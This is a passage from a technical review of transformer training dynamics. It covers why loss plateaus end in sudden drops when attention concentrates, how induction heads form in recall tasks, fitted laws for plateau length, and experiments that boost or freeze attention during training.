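After the last row, the loss in the full equations falls to 20% in roughly 50 more units of time, about a hundredth of the plateau. The drop is sudden partly because of the shape of the softmax, which would make the attention weight appear to jump even if the gap grew steadily. But the gap's growth also accelerates, taking two thirds of the plateau for the first half-unit and less than a third for the next four units.

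Learning slows again at the end. When $\alpha$ is 0.9, the best $w$ is about 11% above $\sqrt{d}$, because stronger weights make up for the missing attention. The loss then barely changes with the gap $\Delta$, so $\Delta$ grows slowly while $w$ falls back to $\sqrt{d}$.

### Two attention patterns in a chain

Recall requires two attention patterns, and the second depends on the first. Reddy studied this case by replacing the two-layer network with a formula for an induction head. One version of the formula had a parameter for how much the final item attends to labels in general. The abrupt transition still occurred when this parameter was fixed at zero, so the rise in total attention to the labels that precedes the transition does not cause it.

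Reddy then reduced the problem to three numbers. The Greek letters in the original clash with the ones used above, so call them $b_1$, $b_2$ and $c$:

- $b_1$ is the first-layer score for attending to the preceding token.
- $b_2$ is how strongly the second layer matches the query to the information that the first layer copied.
- $c$ is how well the output stage converts a label's vector into a higher score for that label.

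With $N$ pairs in the context, the two attention weights are approximately

$$A_1 = \frac{e^{b_1}}{e^{b_1} + N}, \qquad A_2 = \frac{e^{b_2 A_1}}{e^{b_2 A_1} + 2N}$$

$A_1$ is value-to-key attention and $A_2$ is query-to-value attention. Let $A_0$ be the query's attention to any other single token, and let $M$ be the number of labels in the whole task. The loss is then

$$L = \ln\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-c(A_2 - A_0)} + (M-N)e^{-cA_2}\right)$$

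The $N-1$ wrong labels in the context become less likely relative to the correct label only if $A_2$ exceeds $A_0$. The $M-N$ labels outside the context are easier to rule out because they receive no attention from the query, so raising $c$ makes them less likely even when attention is uniform.

That easier gain starts the process because, when all three numbers are zero, the loss has a slope only in $c$. The slope has size $(M-N)/(M(2N+1))$, which is 0.044 for Reddy's 32 labels and 8 pairs. As the network learns to guess among the labels in the context, $c$ rises. This gives $b_2$ a gradient, and the change in $b_2$ then gives $b_1$ a gradient. The loss then drops suddenly, which Reddy calls a cliff.

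The formula also predicts that if every label appears in every context, $M = N$ and the slope in $c$ disappears. The starting point is then a saddle, where the loss is flat but falls away in some directions. Reddy tested this with eight labels and eight pairs. In the reduced model, only two of six runs found the recall solution, and the other four drifted slowly towards a worse one. The full two-layer network also learned reliably only when there were more labels than pairs. So in this task, an easier and less accurate strategy helps the network reach the induction head.

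Reddy chose these three numbers by hand, but Muşat and colleagues showed that gradient descent arrives at the same three in a network with two single-head attention layers and a linear output. Each layer writes its output to separate coordinates instead of adding it to the residual stream. They proved that if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training never leaves a 19-dimensional part of the parameter space, however large the network is. In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and these correspond to $b_1$, $b_2$ and $c$. Holding the other 16 at zero sped up learning slightly but otherwise barely changed the learning curve.

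They derived how long each of the three remaining numbers takes to reach 1/2. The output number $c$ reaches it first, after a time proportional to the number of pairs $N$. Then $b_2$ and $b_1$ reach it, in that order, both after times proportional to $N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the wait about four times as long, whereas doubling the sequence length in the single-location task only doubles it.

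The two factors of $N$ come from two dilutions. With untrained attention, the query receives an average of the whole context, in which the right label has a share of about $1/(2N)$. This is enough to train $c$, after which attending more to the right label lowers the loss. The second layer has to pick out that label by the identity of its key token, which the untrained first layer has passed on at a strength of roughly $1/N$. The gradient for $b_2$ is a product of these two diluted signals. An exponent of 2 is close to the 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured for recall in an ordinary transformer.

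The proof depends on the simplifying assumptions that the query is always about the last pair, all vectors are exactly perpendicular, and a position can't attend to itself. The last assumption makes the early signal cleaner than normal. Under the usual mask, a key token also attends to itself, so the first weak signal points to the key token's position as well as the value token's. Muşat and colleagues found the same circuit in a more standard two-layer transformer, but the theorem on timing does not cover that model.

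Attention has only begun to change when $b_1$ and $b_2$ both reach 1/2. With 32 pairs, value-to-key attention is then 0.026, compared with 0.016 under uniform attention, and query-to-value attention is only about 1% above uniform. The attention traces would still show a plateau at this point.

This helps to explain why the two traces rise together in experiments although $b_2$ starts to grow before $b_1$. Query-to-value attention depends on the product $b_2A_1$. In the version of the formula that Muşat and colleagues use, when $b_2$ is 6 and there are 32 pairs, query-to-value attention is only 0.017 if value-to-key attention is uniform, but 0.78 if value-to-key attention is 0.9. The second layer can therefore make substantial progress towards matching keys before query-to-value attention rises noticeably, because the first layer has not yet given it much key information to match.

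When attention patterns are useful separately, a network can learn them one at a time. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained a single attention layer on sequences in which each token depended on three groups of earlier positions. Attending to any one group improves the predictions a little, and the network learned the groups one after another, with a separate drop in the loss for each. Similarly, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), each drop in the loss came from learning one row of the required attention pattern. We should expect a single jump for two patterns, as in recall, when neither is much use without the other.

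### Why the weights end up near 0 and 1

Trained networks concentrate their attention even on recall, which doesn't strictly require it. Part of the reason is that attention produces an average.

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, analysed a layer that classifies sequences into two classes:

$$f(X) = v^\top X^\top \text{softmax}(Kp)$$

The rows of $X$ are the tokens, the rows of $K$ are their key vectors, $p$ is a trainable query vector, and $v$ turns the weighted average of the tokens into a single number. If we hold $v$ fixed for now, each token has a value that measures how far it pushes the output towards the correct class. If three tokens have values of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2, uniform attention gives 0.47. Any mixture gives less than 1.0, and the output approaches 1.0 only as all the attention moves to the best token. So if the loss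 always falls as the output improves, moving more attention to the best token always lowers it.

Since softmax weights never reach exactly 0 or 1, this gain never runs out, and $p$ grows without limit. Its length controls how sharp the attention is, and its direction controls where the attention goes. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, the direction settles on the solution of

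$$\min_p \|p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p^\top(k_{\text{selected}} - k_i) \geq 1 \ \text{for every other token } i$$

for all training sequences at once. This is the problem that a support vector machine solves, a classical method that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Here the selected tokens are on one side and all the others are on the other.

Attention may settle on a token that isn't the best one. Gradient descent is guaranteed to find the best token from any starting point only in a narrow case, with a single training sequence in which all the other tokens are equally good. In general, the proof guarantees only a locally optimal token, one that is better than its closest competitors, and only if training starts with a large enough $p$ in roughly the right direction. Training can therefore end with attention concentrated on the wrong token, and an entropy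 curve alone would not reveal the error. When $v$ and $p$ are learned together, the results describe the best solution for each limit on their size, not the path that gradient descent takes. The theorems also don't cover how long any of this takes.

The same paper also tested its prediction on a vision transformer trained for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Attention from the token used for classification became sparser as the last layer's query-key matrix grew. This matches the prediction, but it doesn't show that the selected patches were the ones the margin theory would pick.

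*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a less extreme end to training. It studies next-token prediction with one attention layer and one output layer, called the decoder. The analysis distinguishes tokens by how specific they are to one continuation. Suppose the current token is "New" and the next is either "York" or "Zealand". If "subway" occurs only in passages that continue with "York", it is a distinct token. If "the" occurs in both kinds of passage, it is a common token. Attention from "New" starts out uniform, then shifts during training from "the" to "subway". When there are several distinct tokens, the one that occurs most often with "New" gradually displaces the others.

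The scanning phase ends before all the attention is on one token, because the error signal that reaches the attention layer shrinks as the decoder's predictions become accurate. After a time of about $2K\ln M/\eta$, where $K$ is the number of possible next tokens, $M$ the size of the vocabulary and $\eta$ the decoder's learning rate, the leading token's advantage grows only logarithmically. The pattern then looks frozen, which is the "snap" of the title. For a fixed attention learning rate, a higher decoder learning rate freezes the pattern earlier and leaves it less sparse. Tian and colleagues saw this in synthetic data. In transformers with one and three layers trained on Wikipedia text, they found that attention in the lowest layer also became sparse and then stopped changing.

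The two papers together suggest that attention has no natural point at which it stops getting sparser, but that training may become extremely slow before attention gets very sharp. How sharp it is by then depends on learning rates and training time as well as the task. The assumptions of *Scan and Snap* limit how far it applies to recall. The network has no information about position, and the sequences are infinitely long. The paper also assumes that the decoder learns much faster than attention, whereas the equations of Zucchet and colleagues' model imply that $w$ learns first. Because recall pairs tokens differently in each sequence, no token there is specific to one answer, so by this definition they are all common tokens. The copied key makes the right value token stand out, but a single layer can't supply that key.

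### Plain networks also learn in jumps

None of this makes attention necessary for sudden learning. Take a network with no attention and just two weights in a row, whose output is $uvx$ and whose target is $x$. The gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$ and the gradient for $v$ is proportional to $u$. If they start out equal, their product $q = uv$ follows

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = 2q(1-q)$$

$q$ takes 2.4 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. With more layers or more directions to learn, such networks can go through several plateaus. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes this as saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training from small initial weights passes near one saddle after another and the loss alternates between long flat stretches and sharp drops. Mathematicians have proved this for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks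 on particular data, but not for the whole course of training in deeper networks.

Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that their model resembles the two-weight network. Once attention has begun to rise, the model's loss is close to $(\alpha w - \sqrt{d})^2/2d$, which also depends on a product of two learned quantities. They conclude that other parts of a transformer could also produce sudden gains.

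In the two-weight network, the plateau is long because the weights start close to zero, but its length depends only on the logarithm of their initial size. Starting $q$ at one millionth instead of one thousandth lengthens the time it takes to reach 0.1 from 2.4 to 5.8. In the single-location model, the dilution of attention across tokens makes the wait grow in direct proportion to their number. A plateau that gets much longer when only irrelevant tokens are added is therefore better evidence for the attention explanation than a sharp drop in the loss. Supplying the right attention pattern from outside removed the plateau in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, which is stronger evidence still.

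Attention can also be delayed because the other weights have already fitted the training data without it, rather than because they have learned too little, as in the single-location model. This can happen in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) measured the gradient that reached the attention scores of a transformer learning modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. After the feed-forward layer had memorised the training answers, there was almost no error left to correct, and the gradient became tiny.

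The theory is also difficult to apply to large language models. Many reports of emergence plot an ability against the total computation used for training, which combines the size of the model with the number of training steps, but the theory concerns only the steps. Zucchet and colleagues point out that if an ability appears in a larger model that also trained for longer, the curve can't show whether the ability came from the extra size or from attention concentrating during the extra training.

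## What decides when attention concentrates, and in what order?

The simple models predict that the wait grows with the number of irrelevant tokens. Zucchet and colleagues measured how fast it grows in the recall task. They trained the four-layer transformer on lists of different lengths and on different vocabularies, and counted the steps each network needed to reach 5% accuracy. Without repeated keys, a power law fits the results well ($R^2 = 0.98$):

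$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\, N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\, N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the wait by $2^{0.79} \approx 1.7$, and doubling the number of pairs multiplies it by $2^{2.25} \approx 4.8$. For a vocabulary of 256 tokens, the formula gives about 22,500 steps with 16 pairs and 107,000 with 32.

The exponent for pairs is more than twice what the single-location model would predict. Zucchet and colleagues conjecture that this is because the network has to learn two attention patterns jointly, and each layer adds to the exponent. That would fit the quadratic law of Muşat and colleagues. The proposed reason for the low vocabulary exponent is that a larger vocabulary mainly slows the network in learning how to process a token once it attends to it, and in recall the residual connections already handle most of that processing.

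Two details of the measurement may also have raised the exponent for pairs. Long lists and large vocabularies needed smaller learning rates, which usually means more training steps. Also, with fewer than 20 pairs, a network that picks one of the value tokens at random is right more than 5% of the time, so on short lists the network may have passed the 5% threshold when it learned to guess rather than when it learned to recall.

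In other settings, the wait grows much more slowly with context length. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) derives a wait proportional to $N/\log N$ for a context of length $N$, so doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens multiplies the wait by about 1.8. The derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a particular encoding of relative position. The paper notes that other optimisers and encodings introduce effects that the theory omits.

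### The optimiser and the position of the relevant token

Zucchet and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on the single-location model's regression task. They placed the relevant token at a random position in each sequence and marked it with an extra input feature. The table shows how the fitted wait changes when the sequence length $T$ or the vector dimension $d$ doubles. In the recall row, the number of pairs stands in for $T$ and the vocabulary size for $d$.

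| Setting | Fitted growth | Doubling $T$ | Doubling $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, four layers, Adam | $T^{2.25}d^{0.79}$ | × 4.8 | × 1.7 |
| Single-location model | $T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$ | × 2.0 | × 1.4 |
| One layer, one head, SGD | $T^{1.07}d^{1.44}$ | × 2.1 | × 2.7 |
| One layer, one head, Adam | $T^{0.57}d^{1.31}$ | × 1.5 | × 2.5 |
| Two layers, Adam, random position | $T^{0.58}d^{1.31}$ | × 1.5 | × 2.5 |
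| Two layers, Adam, fixed position | $T^{0.29}d^{1.22}$ | × 1.2 | × 2.3 |

On the hardest versions of the task, Adam escaped the plateau almost a hundred times faster than SGD. A likely reason is that diluted attention makes the early gradients tiny, which slows SGD, while Adam's adaptive step sizes partly compensate. The long plateaus in theories based on plain gradient descent are therefore a poor guide to how many steps a network trained with Adam will need.

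The wait before attention concentrates depends less on sequence length when the relevant token is always in the same position. With 256 tokens and 64 dimensions, the two fitted laws predict that the wait is about 2.5 times as long when the network has to find a marked token as when the position is fixed. Removing the marker hardly changed the law for fixed positions, which suggests that those networks were using position alone. This matters for recall because key copying can use a fixed offset of one token, but selection has to match content.

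We shouldn't rely on the exact exponents. Another fit, apparently for the same two-layer setup with a random position, gives $T^{0.80}$ instead of $T^{0.58}$. Either the fits cover different ranges or the true relationship isn't quite a power law, and in both cases extrapolating to sequences thousands of times longer would be risky.

### Why repetition shortens the plateau

If dilution causes the delay, more copies of the relevant token should shorten it. In the single-location model, $B$ copies receive $B$ times as much total attention at the start, so both the output weights and the attention scores get larger gradients. The escape time becomes proportional to $\sqrt{d}\,T/B$, and simulations gave an exponent of −0.99 for $B$.

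In the recall experiments, Zucchet and colleagues varied how often the list contained the query's key followed by its partner. Repeating the pair made emergence up to four times faster, as measured on test lists without repetition.

Repetition can also occur across sequences. In a test of this, two vocabulary tokens served as the query more often than the others. These tokens' partners still changed from one sequence to the next, so the network couldn't memorise the answers. The network learned up to twice as fast, again measured on test data without the repetition.

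It is less obvious why this second kind helps, since it adds no relevant tokens to any one sequence. In the single-location model, suppose that one particular vector occupies the relevant position with probability $p$. The output weights for that vector then improve sooner than the rest. Once they are useful, attention to the relevant position starts to rise, and this rise speeds up learning for all the other vectors too. The escape time is proportional to

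$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

For $d = 64$, this is about 17% shorter at $p = 0.1$ than without repetition, and about 75% shorter at $p = 0.5$. Below roughly $p = 0.03$, the formula gives no speed-up. At $p = 1$, the dimension no longer matters, because the network only has to learn what to do with a single vector.

Both kinds of repetition have drawbacks. Overrepresenting one vector leaves fewer examples of the others, so the model that escapes the plateau first is slower to finish learning. In recall, repetition within a list also creates a shortcut. If the query's pair occurs at least twice, the network can output the most frequent value token without using the query. With 32 pairs and an average of four copies, the sampling procedure in the paper's appendix would make this shortcut work in about 92% of training sequences. About 6% would contain exactly one copy of the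 query's pair.

Heavy repetition caused this kind of overfitting. Repetition always sped up learning on the training data, but too much of it held back accuracy on lists without repetition. In some runs, that accuracy began to rise only late in training, which Zucchet and colleagues attribute to the few training sequences without repeated pairs. An early drop in training loss can therefore mean that the network has learned the shortcut rather than the recall circuit.

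### Sparser patterns are not always harder

Repeated copies make the target pattern less sparse and easier to learn, but the linear-map experiments in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* show that sparsity alone does not fully explain the difficulty.

In this task, the network receives a random row of $S$ bits and has to predict a second row. Each bit of the second row is the parity of $s$ chosen bits from the first, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The choice of bits is fixed throughout training, so the ideal attention pattern is known exactly. The experimenters trained one-layer transformers for 10,000 steps on every value of $s$ for rows of 8, 16 and 32 bits.

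With 8 bits, the networks learned every pattern. With 16, they struggled most when each output depended on about half the bits. With 32, they almost always failed unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them.

One reason may be the number of possible patterns. There are 32 ways to choose one bit from 32, one way to choose all of them, and about 600 million ways to choose 16. But this can't be the whole explanation, because there are also only 32 ways to choose 31 bits, and the networks seem to have failed there too. Parity is also unusual in that a nearly correct pattern doesn't improve predictions, because a network that has found all but one of the relevant bits can still do no better than chance.

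In the regression and recall tasks, any copy of a repeated token supplies the answer, so attending to one copy already helps. In a linear map, each additional relevant bit is another one the network has to find. This is the main difference between the two cases, and it means that difficulty depends on both the number of relevant tokens and whether the network can benefit from finding only some of them.

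Finding the relevant bits and computing their parity are both hard, so a network may fail this task even if it attends to the right positions. To separate the two difficulties, the experimenters added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions before the softmax. With 16 bits and $s = 8$, a normal network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but a network with the bonus learned the task in under 1,000. Computing parity was therefore comparatively easy once the network attended to the right positions.

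### The same pattern in a longer context

The paper's second task keeps the pattern simple and changes the length of the sequence. It uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a lookup table sets each cell's next colour based on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Cells take one of four colours, and each 16-row sequence follows one of 256 tables. A four-layer network has to work out from the earlier rows which table applies.

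The network only needs to attend to the same three neighbouring cells in the row above, however wide the rows are. Wider rows still lengthened the plateau, and with rows of 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps. With a bonus added to the scores of the correct cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every width.

Adding a few rows to a sequence beyond the second shortened the plateau, but adding more lengthened it. A second row of 64 cells provides only 64 examples of the rule, too few to identify the table reliably, so the first few extra rows made the rule easier to infer. Changing the number of tables or colours mostly left the plateau unchanged, except where the task became too hard to learn. Unlike context length, which affects how long learning takes to start, these features affect how much there is to learn after the plateau.

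### More heads, more layers or a different mixing rule

On both tasks, networks with more heads reached a lower loss. The paper's explanation is that each head searches for a pattern separately, so more heads mean more chances to find it. With the total width fixed at 128, even 128 heads with one dimension each could learn a linear map. The same arrangement learned cellular automata much more slowly, probably because heads that small can't carry enough information about the lookup table.

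Zucchet and colleagues found the opposite on their regression task, where doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12%. But they measured the time to escape the plateau, whereas the other result is the loss after a fixed amount of training. Their task also needs only one pattern, so extra heads are less useful, and they did not adjust the learning rate for each size. Neither result shows that more heads always make attention concentrate sooner.

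Depth helped only on tasks that required it. Extra layers improved learning on cellular automata with many lookup tables, but networks with 8 or 12 layers failed on linear maps that a one-layer network could solve.

MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, did better still on linear maps, learning them about ten times faster than a transformer. It combines positions with learned weights that stay the same for every input. With 32 bits and three relevant bits per output, it was the only architecture tested that made progress. Its advantage disappeared on cellular automata, probably because it has to learn the three-cell window separately at each position, while a transformer can reuse one rule everywhere.

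Recall is harder with fixed weights because the position of the relevant pair varies between sequences. The paper cautions that both synthetic tasks use position-based patterns, and that content-based ones, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently.

### Important patterns come first

When each pattern is useful on its own, the order depends largely on how much each one improves the predictions. Yüksel and colleagues controlled this in their task with three groups of earlier positions. In the main experiment, the groups were the latest twelve tokens, split into consecutive blocks of four. A different matrix turned each group's tokens into scores for the next token. The most important group's matrix was 1.7 times as strong as the second's, which was 1.7 times as strong as the third's.

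The network had one layer with three heads, which began with uniform attention. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues describe this as a change from competition to cooperation.

In their simplified model, attention to a position initially grows in proportion to the square of the position's importance, so a position 1.7 times as important gains attention about 2.9 times as fast. Since the heads begin almost identical, they all receive nearly the same gradient and move towards the same group. Small differences between them then grow until one head breaks away. Heads that start out exactly identical never separate, and in the experiment a network with such heads learned only the first pattern.

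A head that breaks away doesn't immediately stop attending to the first group. As its value matrix adapts to the second group, the head also applies the new mapping to first-group tokens, which adds an error to the output. The other heads' value matrices shift in the opposite direction and cancel this error. The error and the correction fade as the head's attention moves to the second group. During this stage, a head's contribution can only be understood together with those of the other heads, so its attention row would misrepresent what it does.

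To check whether these changes affected the predictions, Yüksel and colleagues trained other networks that received only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full network's predictions first came close to those of the 4-token network, then the 8-token network, and finally the 12-token network. This suggests that the full network learned each attention pattern together with how to use the tokens that pattern selected.

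Nearness doesn't explain the order, although the most important group in that experiment was also the nearest. When Yüksel and colleagues made the farthest group the most important, the network still learned the groups in order of importance. The stages also appeared with SGD, with two layers, and with fresh data at every step.

Making all three groups equally important reduced the number of stages to two. Which group the network learned first varied by chance, and the network then learned the other two at the same time. Chance played a similar role in linear maps, where every output bit counts equally towards the loss and networks with different random starting weights learned the bits in different orders.

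The amount of training data also limits how many stages the network goes through before its performance on new data stops improving. With 600 examples, it attended to the two most important groups and largely ignored the third. A pattern may therefore be missing because there was too little data for the network to learn it, even if the architecture could represent it.

These results may explain why the heads in Zucchet and colleagues' recall network are nearly identical. Each of the network's two relevant layers needs only one pattern, so once all the heads in a layer have learned it, there is no second pattern for any of them to switch to.

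### Batch size and context size in ordinary text

Longer contexts delay recall, but they can make induction heads emerge earlier in language models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, 2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text with different batch and context sizes. They tracked the highest induction score of any head, fitted three straight lines to its curve, and took the first bend as the point when induction heads emerged.

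Combining these results with six Pythia models, they found that the number of updates before emergence is approximately

$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{(\text{batch size})^{0.37}\,(\text{context size})^{0.62}}$$

where the batch size is the number of sequences per update. The direction of the effect depends on whether we count updates or tokens:

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens |
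|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |

The longer context needs less than a fifth as many updates but almost three times as many tokens. Over three training runs each, the shorter context averaged about 20,300 updates and the longer one about 3,200, so the rule's estimates are the right scale but too low in both cases.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. That figure overstates the rule's accuracy, because both counts include the number of tokens per update, which varies enormously between configurations. In a harder test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the rule explained between 77% and 93% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

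Model size had no significant effect on the timing, from 50 million to about 7 billion parameters. However, the largest model trained for the study had only 350 million parameters, and all the Pythia models used the same batch and context sizes.

The apparent conflict with recall arises because longer sequences add different things in the two tasks. In Zucchet and colleagues' task, every sequence provides one answer to learn from, so extra pairs only make that answer harder to find. In language modelling, each extra token adds a prediction to learn from, and longer passages contain more repeated word pairs. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits usually outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the right token. At very long contexts, the difficulty may outweigh the benefits. One series of their runs shows some sign of this, but they don't consider it established.

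They also examined what kind of repetition the text must contain. They define frequency as the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context, and reliability as how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. For example, a second "New" counts towards frequency, and if "York" follows it both times, that counts towards reliability. They trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two.

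Induction heads formed only above a boundary, which the fitted model places at

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The boundary is at a reliability of about 0.37 when the frequency is 0.1, and about 0.16 when the frequency is 0.9. Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with the two values swapped, but induction heads formed only in the first case. When only one repeated token in ten has the same successor as before, copying the earlier successor usually gives the wrong prediction.

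## What happens when researchers control attention during training?

Longer contexts and more repetition change when attention concentrates, but they also change what else a network learns from the data. Researchers have to change attention directly to find out whether it controls the timing.

When attention to the relevant tokens rises together with accuracy, a third change may be causing both, or improvements in the output weights may be causing attention to concentrate, as they do at first in the single-location model. The order of the changes isn't enough to establish the cause, because an early change can be a side effect that the later one doesn't depend on.

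*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, explains that removing a head after training shows only that the trained model depends on the head. It doesn't show that the ability developed because the head formed.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) had made a similar argument about BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads attend from a word to the words it is grammatically linked to. Across training runs with different random starting weights, the strength of this pattern did not correlate with the model's abilities. To test whether the pattern mattered, they changed the training loss to penalize attention between linked words. When the penalty applied throughout training, BERT did not learn to handle complex grammar. Rewarding the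 same attention lowered the loss early in training but produced a worse model later.

Adding a penalty to the loss controls attention only indirectly, because the network can respond by changing any of its weights. Two studies of smaller transformers intervened inside the network instead.

### Turning attention up or down

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu trained transformers on a moving-window sum. The network receives 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, then a separator, and must produce 16 outputs. The first output copies the first number. Each later output is the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17. If the input starts with 3, 5, 16, 2, the output starts with 3, 8, 4, 1.

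The transformer has one layer with a single head, followed by a feed-forward part. Gopalani and Hu chose linear attention because earlier research had suggested that softmax causes sudden learning by making gradients vanish. The plateau still occurred with linear attention, though it was shorter than with softmax. They used new random sequences at every training step, so the delay can't be a period of memorisation like the one in grokking.

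The network soon gets the first output right, while the overall loss stays on a plateau. The 16 outputs need 31 of 392 possible attention weights, so uniform attention would put about 8% on the correct positions. The measured share of attention on those positions rises gradually from near 0 to about 80%, and it is already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss is barely falling.

At the start of the plateau, the network tends to repeat itself. After about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs match the next one. The network's internal vectors at different output positions also become nearly parallel. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This similarity appears after the attention part of the layer but not before it.

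This helps to explain the plateau. If attention delivers almost the same vector to every output position, the feed-forward part has little information to distinguish the positions, so it can't compute a different sum for each. In a variant of the task where every output was a copy of the first number, identical outputs were correct, and the loss had no noticeable plateau.

To test whether attention controls the delay, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights on the correct positions by a constant $c$ during training. They did this for every output except the first. Linear attention weights don't have to sum to 1, so the weights on the other positions stay the same. If the correct positions have a share $s$ of the attention, multiplying their weights changes that share to

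$$s' = \frac{cs}{cs + 1 - s}$$

The second column of the table applies this formula to uniform attention.

| Factor $c$ | Share on correct positions | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | Shorter plateau, with similarity peaking briefly at about 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.08 | Normal plateau, with similarity peaking at about 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | Longer plateau |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | Much longer plateau |

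Introducing the factor of 10 at step 25, 50 or 75 also helped. The similarity between positions dropped immediately, and the network learned the task sooner than usual.

Because the effect goes in both directions, it is hard to dismiss attention as a side effect of some other change. However, multiplying a weight by 10 also makes the gradient that passes through it about ten times larger, so the head gets a stronger learning signal as well as a better starting pattern. The experiment doesn't separate these two benefits.

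The bonus experiments in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* showed that the result also holds with softmax attention. Adding a bonus $b$ to a score multiplies its weight relative to the others by $e^b$, so a bonus of 2.3 multiplies it by about 10.

Learning an attention pattern doesn't always cause a long delay. When Gopalani and Hu trained transformers to copy or reverse a list, the plateau was very short, even though each output depended on one specific position. One likely reason is that in copying, a little extra attention to the right number already improves the prediction, whereas in the moving-window sum, knowing only one of the two numbers rules out just one of the 17 possible answers.

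### Starting with trained attention

Gopalani and Hu also gave a new network the attention of a fully trained one. They froze the trained embeddings (the vectors for tokens and their positions) and the query and key matrices, then trained the later parts from random weights. The new network learned the task much faster and with almost no plateau. Freezing the trained value and output matrices as well sped up learning slightly more.

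Networks with a trained feed-forward part, or with trained embeddings but untrained attention, still had a long plateau. The embeddings test serves as a control because the attention pattern depends on both the embeddings and the query and key matrices, so the frozen-attention network had to receive both. Since the embeddings alone didn't help, the improvement depended on the correct attention pattern.

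The comparison with the feed-forward part is less fair. A trained feed-forward part is fitted to the vectors that the old attention layer produced, so a new attention layer has to learn to reproduce them. When the attention is frozen instead, the later parts can adapt to whatever it produces. A frozen feed-forward part might therefore help little even if learning modular addition took up much of normal training. The short training time with frozen attention is stronger evidence, because it directly measures how quickly the remaining parts can learn.

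A network can also learn the right attention pattern without changing its query and key matrices. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained transformers on recall with up to 30 pairs. A normal transformer reached 100% accuracy, and one whose query and key matrices stayed at their random starting values reached 97%. The other parts of the network learned to produce vectors that gave useful attention weights when multiplied by these random matrices, and induction heads formed. When the attention weights were random and fixed, accuracy was only 11%, about the same as picking one of the listed values at random. Recall therefore requires the network to learn an attention pattern, but it doesn't have to learn it in any particular set of weights. These are final accuracies, so they don't show whether freezing the matrices delayed learning.

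### Two pairs and a plateau at 50%

The moving-window sum requires attention to fixed positions, whereas recall also requires a head that matches content. Singh and colleagues studied content matching using pictures of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two pictures, each followed by a label, and then a third picture that matched one of the first two. The network had to give the matching picture's label, which was one of five possible labels. The pairing between pictures and labels changed from sequence to sequence.

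Their transformer had two layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. Guessing among all five labels would give 20% accuracy. The model soon reached 50% and stayed there for a while, giving equal probability to the two labels in the sequence, which corresponds to a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%. It also worked on characters and combinations of labels that were not used in training.

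During this rise, all eight heads in the second layer gained induction strength, which is attention to the correct label minus attention to the incorrect one. Head 3 gained it first and became the strongest.

Removing Head 3 from the trained network lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other second-layer head made almost no difference. When Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head, the network was 98% accurate with Head 3, 75% with Head 2 and 65% with Head 5. The heads' contributions add up, so the seven weaker heads together can make up for the loss of Head 3, which is why removing it alone understates its importance.

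To see whether the extra heads mattered for learning, the researchers also trained networks with only one active head in the second layer. Each of the eight heads learned to solve the task by itself, but the jump came later than in the full network. So the extra heads made learning faster but were not necessary for it.

Head 3 was also the fastest of the eight when trained alone, but the rest of the order was different. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest on its own. The order in which heads emerge in the full network therefore doesn't show how quickly each could learn the task alone, because the heads influence one another during training.

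### Clamping parts of the circuit

Singh and colleagues then looked for the parts of the circuit that cause the jump. Their method, clamping, replaces chosen activations with ideal values at every training step while the rest of the network learns as usual. If the jump comes from several parts having to develop together, clamping enough of them should turn it into a smooth curve.

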